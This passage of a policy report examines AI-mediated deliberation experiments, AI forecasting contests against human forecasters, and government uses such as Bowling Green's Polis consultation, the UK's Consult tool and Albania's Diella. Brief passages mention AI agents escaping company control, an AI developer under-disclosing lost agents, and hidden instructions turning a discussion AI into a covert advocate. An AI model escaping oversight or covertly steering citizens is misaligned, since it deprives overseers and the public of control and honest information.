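The models in this study were not told to persuade anyone. Hewitt and colleagues describe the changes in opinion as modest compared with those in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which Hackenburg and others told models to be persuasive. When an institution uses AI in public debate, whoever writes the system's hidden instructions can make it a discussion partner or an advocate, and citizens may not be able to tell which they are talking to. A government could use such instructions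 to capture a consultation without excluding anyone from it.

### Why the results differ

The three main experiments asked people to do different things and measured agreement in different ways.

| | Habermas Machine | Charity study | DeliberationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find a shared statement on a policy question | Divide a budget among three charities | Discuss policy proposals |
| Who communicates | Each person writes privately to the AI | Three people chat live, with the AI in the chat | One person chats with one AI |
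| Time | About 15 minutes per question | 5 minutes per round | About 10 minutes |
| Comparison | Reading others' opinions, or amateur mediators | Live chat without AI | A chat about travel, and earlier deliberative polls |
| Measure | How many group members are on the same side | How similar the proposed budgets are | How spread out opinions are across all participants |
| Result | Less division | No significant gain | No depolarising effect |

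The Habermas Machine was compared with the weakest alternative, reading a few paragraphs instead of having a discussion. The charity study compared AI with a conversation between people who wanted to agree. It also used general-purpose models with fairly simple instructions, while the Habermas Machine's models had learned from thousands of participants which statements people would endorse.

In a written exchange, an AI can collect opinions before it writes anything and consider them all at once, and nobody has to wait for it or interrupt it. In a live five-minute chat, a long message from the AI leaves people less time to read and answer each other.

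The choice of measure may matter even more than these differences. Suppose one group of five splits 4–1 in favour of a policy and another splits 4–1 against it. If discussion makes the first group unanimously in favour and the second unanimously against, division has fallen in both groups by the Habermas Machine's measure. But the ten people are still split five to five, and nobody now agrees with anyone in the other group.

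A small experiment in the Netherlands suggests that AI could encourage group polarisation, in which people move further in the direction their group already leans. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues had groups of four discuss two climate policies with two kinds of AI. One summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. The other used a national survey of more than 12,000 people to find a viewpoint missing from the group, and argued for it. More people moved further in their group's direction with the first AI, while more kept their original position with the second. Only 16 students took part, so the result is little more than a reason to run a larger experiment.

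The virtual assembly in Britain offers some evidence against the worst case, since opinion moved in the same direction across groups on several questions. But its groups were drawn from a representative sample. Groups that people choose for themselves, as they do on social media, would give a consensus-seeking AI a more one-sided set of views to work from.

### Agreement and better decisions

None of these experiments measured whether people made better decisions, and agreement can't be used as a substitute measure. Suppose five people must judge a factual question, such as whether a new road will reduce traffic, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. Their majority will be right about 68% of the time, even though all five will agree from the start only about 9% of the time.

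Now suppose that a mediator always persuades the minority to join the majority. The group becomes unanimous every time, but it is still right only 68% of the time. If the mediator instead supplies good evidence that raises each person's chance of being right to 70%, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, even if two people still disagree. If everyone follows the first speaker, the group is always unanimous but right only 60% of the time. A measure of consensus would therefore rank the group that received evidence last, although it is right most often.

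The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so it can turn five participants' mistaken opinions into a well-written statement that repeats their mistakes. Its designers say that organisers should use it as part of a larger process with carefully chosen participants. It can help with an institution's function of deciding, but someone else must do the learning first. Parisi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Mohammed Alsobay and others as evidence that AI facilitation may not reliably improve how well groups perform, which would matter more than a failure to increase agreement.

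Many political questions have no correct answer. On these questions, agreement has more value in itself, because people are more likely to accept a policy they helped to shape. But a statement that everyone accepts may be too vague to carry out. Anna, Ben and Carla could all endorse a city centre that is "pleasant and easy to reach", and an official would still not know whether to close the road.

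Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, found signs of this trade-off on a platform where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. They compared ten methods of producing a shared statement and had AI judges rate how well each statement represented the participants and how easily a policymaker could act on it. No method ranked first on both measures. The comparison covered only ten deliberations, and human judges might have rated the statements differently.

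The same platform shows how agreement can come from the AI instead of the people. Agents that worked from a stored profile of their user wrote more similar opinions than agents that first interviewed the user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Forethought's sketches of coordination tools also rely on AI delegates, which might find common ground easily because they all run on similar models. A negotiator would need to know whether the other side had accepted a compromise or only the AI delegates had.

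Measures of consensus don't account for the interests of people who did not take part. If Anna, Ben and Carla agree to send traffic down a street where none of them lives, every measure of consensus will improve, even if the street's residents object. This matters most when officials use the results, as in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where organisers used AI to help summarise residents' ideas for the city's future.

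A better experiment would measure what people learn as well as how far they agree. The University of Turku designed one along these lines for spring 2026. The abstract of *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, sets out the design but not the findings. About 400 Finnish university students discuss how higher education should use AI. The researchers separately vary whether students use AI to learn about the subject and whether AI helps to combine their viewpoints. With the four resulting conditions, they can test whether AI does more good as a source of information or as a mediator, and whether each use makes the other more effective.

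This experiment measures knowledge, changes in attitude, trust, and how students judge the discussion and its result. Gains in knowledge would be better evidence of improved deliberation than agreement alone. But there is no established correct answer to how a university should use AI, so even this experiment can't score the policy the students choose.

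## What AI forecasting can add to public decisions

People can check a forecast against what happens, which they can't do with a shared statement about prisons or the voting age. That makes it fairly easy to tell how good AI has become at forecasting, though it is much harder to tell whether good forecasts lead governments to make better decisions.

### From a question to a probability

A forecasting system needs a question with a clear resolution rule, set in advance, for deciding the answer. "Will OpenAI go public soon?" has no such rule. Entrants in a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus instead forecast whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement with the US financial regulator before 15 March 2026, which anyone could check afterwards.

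Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It works in four steps:

1. Several AI agents research the question separately. Each chooses its own news searches and uses the results to decide what to look up next.
2. Each agent writes out its reasoning and gives a probability.
3. A supervising agent looks for disagreements and runs more searches to resolve them, for example by checking a fact or finding out how often similar events have happened.
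4. A statistical correction adjusts the result.

The system uses several agents because a single agent may miss the crucial article or start from the wrong historical frequency. A simple average of the agents' forecasts was hard to beat. When Alur and colleagues had a supervisor model read all the forecasts and choose a final figure, it did worse than the average because it gave outliers too much weight. The supervisor helped only when its job was to look up whatever the agents disagreed about.

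The last step is necessary because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. They may give 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. Suppose three agents give probabilities of 60%, 80% and 90%, which are odds of 1.5, 4 and 9 to 1. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines forecasts by averaging the logarithms of the odds, which here gives about 3.8 to 1, or 79%. If earlier forecasts were too cautious, the developers can raise the combined odds to a power above 1. A power of 1.5 gives about 7.3 to 1, or 88%. The developers must choose the power by comparing past forecasts with outcomes, because the same correction would make a well-calibrated forecast overconfident.

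### Scoring two forecasters

Organisers can compare forecasters by their average Brier scores (squared errors, so lower is better) over many questions. In this invented example, Maya forecasts boldly and Tom cautiously.

| Question | Outcome | Maya | Her score | Tom | His score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the budget pass by June? | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Will unemployment exceed 5%? | No | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
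| Will the minister resign? | No | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Will the rail strike end by Friday? | Yes | 10% | 0.81 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.21 | | 0.21 |

Maya and Tom both leaned the right way on three questions out of four, and they tie because Maya was overconfident by as much as Tom was underconfident. Someone who leaned the same way on each question with 75% confidence would have scored 0.19, while someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. A good score therefore depends on both predicting the right outcome and knowing how sure to be.

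### Results against people

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system from the start-up Preseen came third. Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that each cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by 20 August a bot led the summer cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. When the summer cup ended in September, AI systems took the top two places, and AFP reported that no AI had won the contest before.

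A separate Metaculus contest is a better test of whether AI has caught up, because it compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten bots that did best on other questions. The professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it with each other, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots.

When a yes-or-no question resolves yes, the bot team scores 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* is the probability it gave and *p* is the professionals'. If the bots gave 70% to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 80%, the bots score about −13. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the bots averaged −20.03 per question in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. In the example above, the bots would have scored about −20 if they had given the event 65.5%.

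In the summer contest, the average gap was −0.26, which is like forecasting 79.8% instead of 80%. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a gap this small could easily be luck (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, so part of the bots' strength comes from pooling their forecasts. But pooling helps only when the forecasters are good, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

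ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It uses "dataset" questions, which software generates from statistics such as share prices, and "market" questions, which come from forecasting platforms. In March 2026 the institute introduced a new scale on which 50% is equivalent to guessing and 100% is perfect foresight. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* then reported that superforecasters still led AI on market questions, 80.3% to 75.8%. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on those questions too. The institute considers the results more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead.

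Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes even the tie. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus contest largely avoids this problem because its professionals forecast the same questions at the same time as the bots.

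A more serious complaint is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows them the current prediction-market price for market questions, and Good Judgment notes that forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. However, Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. It did slightly worse than the market, but combining the two did better than the market alone, so the system must have picked up something the traders had missed.

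Copying matters because a ministry's own questions, such as how many people will appeal against a new disability assessment, rarely have a market price to copy. Without one, an AI system has to rely on its own research, so the contest results are only an indirect guide to how well it will do.

### When a better forecast changes a decision

The forecasting contests measure only accuracy, but for a forecast to improve a result, someone also has to ask a useful question, officials have to trust the forecast and act on it, and the action has to work.

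A more accurate forecast may not change a decision. Suppose a health ministry can spend £30 million to prevent an epidemic that would otherwise cost £100 million. Spending the money is worthwhile if the chance of the epidemic is above 30%. If officials believe the chance is 60% and a better forecast puts it at 80%, they should spend the money either way. If they believe it is 20% and the better forecast correctly puts it at 40%, they should now spend the money, which saves £10 million on average. A small improvement in accuracy near the 30% threshold can therefore be worth more than a large one far from it, because it is more likely to change the decision.

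The ministry can therefore get more from forecasts if it works out its threshold first. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion after studying a State Department bureau that used Good Judgment's forecasting tournaments. It recommended building predictions into a decision-making framework and having small strategy teams within each office produce them.

### Whether officials used the forecasts they had

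The best evidence on whether people trust and use forecasts predates AI that could forecast well. In 2010 the US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded points on events such as a North Korean nuclear test. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report one insider's estimate that finished intelligence reports cited it only 10 to 20 times before its funding ended in 2020.

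The agencies also paid for a tournament, which the Good Judgment Project won. The project's forecasts were more accurate than the market's. The agencies circulated the project's training material, but none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use such forecasts in a finished report.

They interviewed 25 national security professionals and sorted the answers by the barriers they mentioned:

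| Barrier | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Not knowing how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficulty of using the platforms | 8% |
| Not understanding how the forecasts were made | 8% |

Bureaucratic politics includes analysts' fear that the forecasts would devalue their expertise or be used to judge their performance, and the question of which agency should run the market. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for senior officials, took on the market and then handed it back to the research agency that had launched it. The research agency decided that running a permanent service was not part of its mission.

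The officials may not be entirely to blame. The claim that the market beat traditional reports comes from a study in which five analysts converted the reports' wording into probabilities after giving their own forecasts on the same questions. *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) disputes that the study established this claim. *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* suggests that forecasters may find it convenient to blame bureaucracy, since many leaders start out keen on these projects. Most of the interviewees also came from the researchers' contacts in forecasting, who may have been more inclined than most to fault the agencies.

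AI removes some of the practical obstacles to using forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI system can answer an official's own question the same day and explain its reasoning. But hardly any interviewees thought that difficult platforms or unexplained forecasts were the main problem. Even if forecasts are cheaper, an office still has to be responsible for them and a decision-maker has to want a number.

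Changing how forecasts are presented may help a little. Perry World House's *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022) advises intelligence agencies to use explicit percentages. In 2026 the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, ran a competition to turn forecasts about AI into policy advice. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* explains that it did so because an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

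There is much less evidence on AI forecasts inside government. A UK civil service blog, the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, treats "prediction engines" for ministers as one future scenario. Outside government, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes predictions from three AI companies beside those of experts and the Metaculus community. Readers can compare their accuracy, but that comparison can't show whether a minister who reads the forecasts will choose better policies.

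### Distant and rare events

Questions in forecasting contests usually resolve within months, while a law on AI may matter for decades. Good results in contests may not carry over to forecasts of such a law's long-term effects, and nobody can check those forecasts for years.

Simulations can test forecasts without waiting for real events to unfold. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran computer games and an epidemic model up to a certain point and gave 24 AI models a report on the situation to forecast from. They then ran the simulations onward from that point about 1,000 times to measure how likely each outcome was. The AI models were tested on low reasoning settings, so specialised forecasting systems might do better.

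In a strategy game, the models badly underestimated growth over long periods. Outcomes should exceed a good forecaster's 75th percentile at most 25% of the time, but when the models forecast 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded theirs 56% of the time on average. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States.

People and AI systems have made a similar mistake about AI itself. According to Alexander, top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, that year. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved later that year, and Buterin cited the proof as his example of how far AI had come. One surprise at 5% proves little, but underestimating progress every year is a problem for any regulator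 hoping to use forecasts to prepare for the next generation of systems.

Forecasts of rare events are also hard to check, because even very different forecasts can make the same outcome likely. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99% under the first forecast and 90% under the second. Ten quiet years would therefore barely help anyone choose between them, although the second forecaster thinks the danger is ten times as great.

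Researchers can run the simulations enough times to measure how often rare events happen. In a city-building game, the events in one set of questions happened in about 1.5% of runs on average, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated the probabilities by less. An agency that took such forecasts literally would spend far too much on unlikely dangers and might start to ignore warnings altogether.

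### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some forecasts affect what they predict. If a system gives an 80% chance that hospitals will run out of beds, and the ministry responds by adding enough beds to prevent a shortage, the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.64 even though it was useful. A published forecast that a bank will fail can help cause the failure by frightening customers into withdrawing their money.

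The ministry can avoid some of this by asking for two conditional forecasts: the chance of a shortage if it adds beds, and the chance if it doesn't. These are closer to what decision-makers need, but only one of the conditions will come true, so nobody can score the other forecast.

Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The newer simulations gave mixed results. When Lee and colleagues told the models one true fact about how a strategy game would continue, the models usually changed their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount, and on average the forecasts got no better. In the epidemic simulation, they asked how many people would catch the disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models in that comparison did better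 than a method that ignored the vaccine, but epidemics follow fairly well-known equations, unlike the effects of AI policy.

### A misleading forecast about an AI law

Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead people about a policy's effects. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the US economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. They may win because the economy is already bad, and then the correct answer is yes even if their victory does no harm.

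The same thing could happen with a law that requires a licence to develop frontier AI. Suppose there is a 30% chance that early 2027 is alarming, with AI agents escaping control at several companies, and a 70% chance that it is calm. Congress is much more likely to pass the law after an alarming start. The law reduces the chance of a serious AI accident in 2028 by a fifth in either case:

| Early 2027 | Chance that the law passes | Accident risk with the law | Accident risk without it |
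|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming (30%) | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Calm (70%) | 10% | 8% | 10% |

Suppose the risk of an accident would be about 18% if Congress passed a law regardless of what happened in early 2027, and 22% if it never passed the law. A legislator asks an AI system how likely an accident is if the law passes, and how likely if it doesn't. The correct answers are 33% and 13%, because most futures in which the law passes are alarming and most in which it doesn't are calm. The legislator could wrongly conclude from these answers that the law more than doubles the risk.

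The legislator could avoid the mistake by asking for one forecast for an alarming 2027 and another for a calm one. But many other factors affect both the law and the risk, such as who controls Congress and how fast capabilities grow. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations. No human team would forecast them one by one, but an AI system could. Alexander writes that at least one company already tries something like this, although no study shows how well it works. The comparison can still mislead if the system leaves out an important factor.

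The resolution rule can also mislead. If the forecast covers only accidents that become public, and the law makes companies report accidents, the share that becomes public might rise from 40% to 80%. The chance of a publicly known accident would then rise from about 9% to 14%, even though the law had made accidents less likely. California found that OpenAI had lost control of agents far more often than it had disclosed, which suggests that this would be a real problem.

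A government can test the effects of smaller policies directly. It could introduce a new inspection rule at randomly chosen data centres and compare them with the rest. Random selection would keep differences in danger between the centres from systematically skewing the comparison. If officials asked an AI system to forecast the rule's effect beforehand, they could then check the forecast against the result. A national licensing law covering a handful of developers leaves no comparable group, so any forecast of its effect will depend on assumptions that legislators have to examine for themselves.

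## What happens when governments use these tools

Governments have mostly tried using AI to read what large numbers of people tell them, a simpler task than forecasting the effects of a law. Officials who ask the public a question may get thousands of answers and have too few staff to read them closely. A tool that sorts answers well in tests can still fail in practice, because residents may not take part, officials may ignore the result, or people with money at stake may interfere.

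### Bowling Green's plan for 2050

Planners expect the population of Bowling Green, Kentucky, to double by 2050. In early 2025 its local governments held a month-long online conversation about what residents wanted from that growth. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, describes how clergy, teachers, business owners and neighbourhood leaders first listened to residents in their living rooms. The organisers had concluded from earlier projects that people take part when someone they trust invites them and when they expect leaders to listen.

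The conversation ran on Polis, a website where people post short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on those of others. Nobody can reply to a statement, so there are few opportunities to quarrel, but also few to change someone's mind. Polis groups people who vote alike, which shows organisers what has support in every group. Jigsaw, a research unit at Google, then used a set of AI tools called Sensemaker to sort the statements into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and summarise them. For example, the AI found that residents wanted the city to have its own identity and not copy Nashville.

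Nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of the community, took part and cast over a million votes. Sources differ on how many ideas were put to the vote. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* counts 3,940, while Lukensmeyer writes that residents submitted 2,000 ideas, in which the AI found 3,940 "unique concepts". Jigsaw's count is probably the better one because Jigsaw processed the data. Each idea would then have received about 250 votes on average, from about 3% of the participants. The typical participant therefore saw only a small part of what the others had written, and hardly anyone could have judged from their own reading whether the AI's summary was fair.

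According to Lukensmeyer, the participants' demographics closely matched the community's. That is reassuring, but these people still chose to take part, so a retired teacher who joins may want different things from one who doesn't.

Jigsaw says the project produced insights "in minutes rather than months", but turning them into policy is taking years. By April 2026, people preparing the county's new comprehensive plan had sorted the ideas under the plan's usual headings, such as housing and transport, and marked them as widely supported, widely disliked or divisive. They looked at how evenly support was spread across groups, which the overall percentage can hide. For example, if two groups are the same size, an idea has 70% support overall whether they support it at 72% and 68% or at 95% and 45%.

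Residents strongly supported more pavements, protection for farmland, and having sewers ready before new houses are built. They disliked more billboards along the motorway and tended to dislike branding the city an "AI capital". Opinions on cycling projects were more mixed when the projects required large tax increases or left less room for cars. The comprehensive plan is part of the 2027 planning cycle, so nobody knows yet whether a million votes will change what the county builds.

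### Sorting consultation responses in Britain

Bowling Green had no human analysis of the million votes to compare with the AI's. The UK government did make such a comparison when it tested Consult, a tool its AI team built to analyse public consultations. In May 2025 it reported the first live trial, on a Scottish Government consultation about how to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The consultation had received more than 2,000 responses. Consult proposed a list of themes, Scottish officials corrected the list, and Consult then assigned each response to the themes. The results were nearly identical to those of officials who had analysed the responses themselves. The UK government estimated that Consult could save 75,000 days of work a year across all its consultations, roughly the work of 340 full-time staff.

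This is better evidence than a vendor's promise because the consultation was real and officials did the same job for comparison. But the government measured agreement with human readers, who also make mistakes, and close agreement on the main themes can hide errors on rare ones. If 20 of the 2,000 responses warned that a filler reacts badly with a common medicine, and the tool put half of them under the wrong theme, the warning's share would fall from 1% to 0.5%. That would hardly change the overall picture, even though the warning might be the most useful information in the consultation.

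The evaluation also contains little about what happens when respondents adapt. Lobbyists used to send officials thousands of identical letters, which were easy to spot. They can now have AI write thousands of different ones, and a tool that counts themes would report strong public feeling.

### California's platform after the fires

Governor Gavin Newsom's administration set up Engaged California after the Palisades fire of early 2025 to hear from residents about recovery and rebuilding. Lukensmeyer reports that tens of thousands of people took part in its first phase, posting ideas and voting on other people's. The organisers then identified the main themes and disagreements and invited participants to discuss the hardest questions in more depth.

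People without reliable internet access or digital skills were under-represented. The organisers tried printed materials, participation by phone and community centres with internet access, but these didn't solve the problem. Fire survivors who have lost their homes and computers may have the most to say about rebuilding but find it harder to take part online.

California provided its information in eight languages and let people write in their own, but the platform did not translate their comments. A Korean speaker might not be able to read a comment posted in Armenian, so participants were partly holding separate conversations on the same website. This is the easiest of California's problems to fix, because current language models can translate short comments cheaply.

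The platform's political survival is less certain. It belongs to the state's Office of Data and Innovation, whose director reports to the governor, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Lukensmeyer asks whether it will follow other democratic innovations that did well under one leader and declined under the next. The link to the governor brought the project money and attention, but it also means a governor can end it alone.

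### A lottery and a vote in Colorado

Fort Collins, Colorado, settled a dispute without using AI. The city owned a 165-acre site where a university stadium had stood. Some residents wanted to restore natural habitat there, others wanted trails and sports facilities, and neighbours worried about traffic. Public meetings had turned into shouting matches.

The city council chose 20 residents by a lottery designed to match the city's population. They met for 30 hours over two weekends and received a small payment, meals and childcare. A committee of 12 other residents chose the background material. The 20 residents questioned specialists, heard from the opposing sides, and proposed a mix of recreation, habitat restoration, outdoor education and cultural space that none of the organised groups had suggested.

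One group that wanted a single use for the site then collected enough signatures to put its own plan on the ballot. The council added the assembly's plan as a separate question. The assembly's plan won 67% support and the rival plan 45%. These add up to 112%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 12% of voters supported both plans.

Lukensmeyer concludes that voters trusted the deliberative process more. They may also have liked a plan that gave most people something. The result is still impressive because the plan had to persuade thousands of people who had not taken part in the deliberation. No such test has followed any experiment with AI mediators, including those with the Habermas Machine.

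The assembly's 20 members spent a combined 600 hours on one question. In Bowling Green, participants cast about 125 votes each, which would take around 20 minutes at ten seconds a vote. A council with a long list of problems and no idea where to start needs a tool like Polis, which can show what thousands of people already think about hundreds of subjects. Fort Collins already knew what its residents wanted and needed a way to choose, so it was better served by an assembly, which can show what a few people would think after studying one subject.

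### Who stays away

Public deliberation depends on volunteers, and AI may put some of them off. People in laboratory experiments often like an AI mediator's work, but they have already agreed to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, used a survey experiment on 1,850 German adults to study the decision to take part in deliberation.

Each person read short descriptions of six tasks, chosen at random from a list of 12 that included selecting participants, summarising contributions and checking facts. In three of the descriptions, also chosen at random, AI would do the task, and in the other three people would. After each description, respondents rated on a seven-point scale how interested they would be in joining such a session, and answered questions about how fair, open and trustworthy it would be.

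AI lowered interest by 0.30 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34). The share willing to take part fell from 47.4% to 40.0%, a loss of about one willing person in six. Expected quality fell by 0.29 points. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the "AI penalty".

The penalty depended on respondents' view of AI, but not on their general attitude to technology. It rose by 0.13 points for each additional point on a scale of perceived AI risk. For an otherwise typical person, the penalty comes to about 0.47 points if they are one standard deviation more worried than average, and 0.13 if they are one standard deviation less worried. The penalty was smaller for people who saw more benefits in AI, used it more often, or thought it could develop human qualities such as a sense of humour. Of the 761 people who had no interest in at least one of the AI-run sessions, 45% gave distrust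 or fear of AI as the reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with people.

The respondents read only a sentence about each task, so the study measures first impressions, which a real invitation from a trusted neighbour might overcome. Bowling Green may also have avoided much of the penalty because residents never had to talk to the AI system, which sorted their ideas afterwards.

The penalty would do the most damage in a consultation about AI itself. Suppose a government invites equal numbers of people who are worried and unworried about AI to discuss whether to pause its development, and 100 from each group would join if a person ran the session. If an AI moderator puts off 25 of the worried and 10 of the unworried, the worried make up 45% of the session instead of half, and the government hears less concern about AI than it otherwise would. Organisers who know about this skew can correct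 for it by selecting people partly by their attitude to AI, as they already do by age and region.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania gave an AI system a more prominent place in government than any of these projects did. Diella began as a government chatbot in January 2025. Later that year, Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a member of his cabinet, presenting it as a minister in charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Tirana Times reports that he promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", and that a presidential decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella.

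The idea has some logic, since software can't accept cash or favour a cousin when it scores bids, as an official can. But people build and run the software, in this case at the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI). In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors obtained security measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025).

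IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. It also reports an order to seize more than €40 million in assets. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. On 26 August 2026 police arrested a businessman they had wanted for months. Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026) reports that prosecutors consider him a central figure in the group.

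These are allegations, and nobody had been indicted when IntelliNews reported on the case in mid-August. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders, and there is no evidence that anyone tampered with the system. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted the irony that the system's first year as a minister ended with its developer under investigation for bid-rigging.

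It is also unclear how much Diella does. IntelliNews writes that the government has not fully explained how the system will oversee tenders, although it says the decisions will be auditable. JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) describes a November 2026 video in which Diella was still promoting government policy, this time a plan for centralised purchasing. So the project has not yet shown whether AI can reduce corruption in procurement.

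People could capture even an honest AI evaluator by choosing how it weights the criteria. Suppose two companies bid for a contract. The first asks for €100,000 and has two years' experience, and the second asks for €130,000 and has ten. The rules give the lowest price and the longest experience 100 points each and score the other bid in proportion, so the first company gets 100 for price and 20 for experience, and the second gets 77 and 100. If price counts for 80% of the total, the first company wins by 84 to 82. If an official sets the weight at 60%, the second wins by 86 to 68. The AI calculates correctly in both cases.

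Threatening a competitor into withdrawing an appeal would work just as well if an AI evaluated the bids as if a person did. In the Chinese study of facial recognition, governments used AI for the purpose they bought it for. The danger in Albania is that a tool meant to protect the public could make a rigged tender look fair, because people may question a machine's decision less than a minister's.

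Albania's prosecutors, an ordinary legal institution, opened the case against AKSHI. An auditable AI system could give prosecutors useful records, such as a log of who changed a weighting and when, but only if someone outside AKSHI keeps those records.

### Whether AI weakens the institutions that use it

Law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI will damage institutions even when nobody is corrupt, and they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They say AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decision-making and isolates people from each other. They think institutions such as universities, the press and the rule of law adapt because the people inside them work together, take intellectual risks and challenge the way things are done.

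The claim about isolation only partly fits Bowling Green. Residents voted alone on a screen and could not answer each other, but the organisers had first brought many of them together in person. The AI did not short-circuit the county's decision either, since people were still discussing the results more than a year later. The isolation claim fits Diella better, because if an AI system did choose the winners of tenders, a losing bidder would have no official to ask for the reasons.

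Loss of expertise is the most plausible of the three dangers and the hardest to see. A junior official who checks a list of themes learns less about cosmetic procedures than one who reads 2,000 responses on the subject, and may eventually be unable to tell when the list is wrong.

*How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*, a paper from the organisation DemocracyNext, uses David Krakauer's distinction between tools that strengthen a skill and tools that replace it. It suggests telling them apart by taking the tool away and seeing what people can still do. Someone who learned arithmetic on an abacus can still calculate without one, but a skill that people have handed over completely to a tool will fade.

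By this standard, citizens lose almost nothing when AI translates and transcribes. They lose some practice when it writes a first summary, which may be worth it if they go on to question the summary. Handing AI the work of making sense of a discussion removes much of the point of having it. California could therefore have used more AI for translation with little risk. Bowling Green's summaries are acceptable as long as people keep examining them, as the county's committees have been doing.

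Officials could run the same test on Consult by asking a team that has used it for two years to analyse one consultation by hand. If that team did much worse than one that had never had the tool, that would be good evidence for part of Hartzog and Silbey's claim. So far, these cases support nothing close to a "death sentence", though none has lasted long enough to rule out a slow loss of skill.

### Knowing what to do and getting it done

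Political scientist Francis Fukuyama doubts that AI will change institutions nearly as much as its makers expect. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, he recalls an engineer at a leading AI company suggesting that advanced AI would soon bring clean water to struggling cities in the developing world. He replies that people already know what a good water system looks like. But residents don't want higher bills, the water authority's workers don't want to lose their jobs to automation, and businesses don't want their streets dug up. The finance minister has other priorities, and in many poor countries armed gangs make money by reselling water. An AI system might understand these obstacles and still be unable to overcome them.

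The Fort Collins case supports his argument. The city had plenty of ideas for its site but no way to choose between them until the council gave 20 residents the job and let everyone vote on the result. Lukensmeyer gives a national example from 2010, when more than 3,400 people in 19 American cities spent a day discussing the national debt. They agreed on a mix of higher revenue and lower spending. Congress reached no agreement and took no meaningful action, and a better summary of the participants' views would not have changed that.

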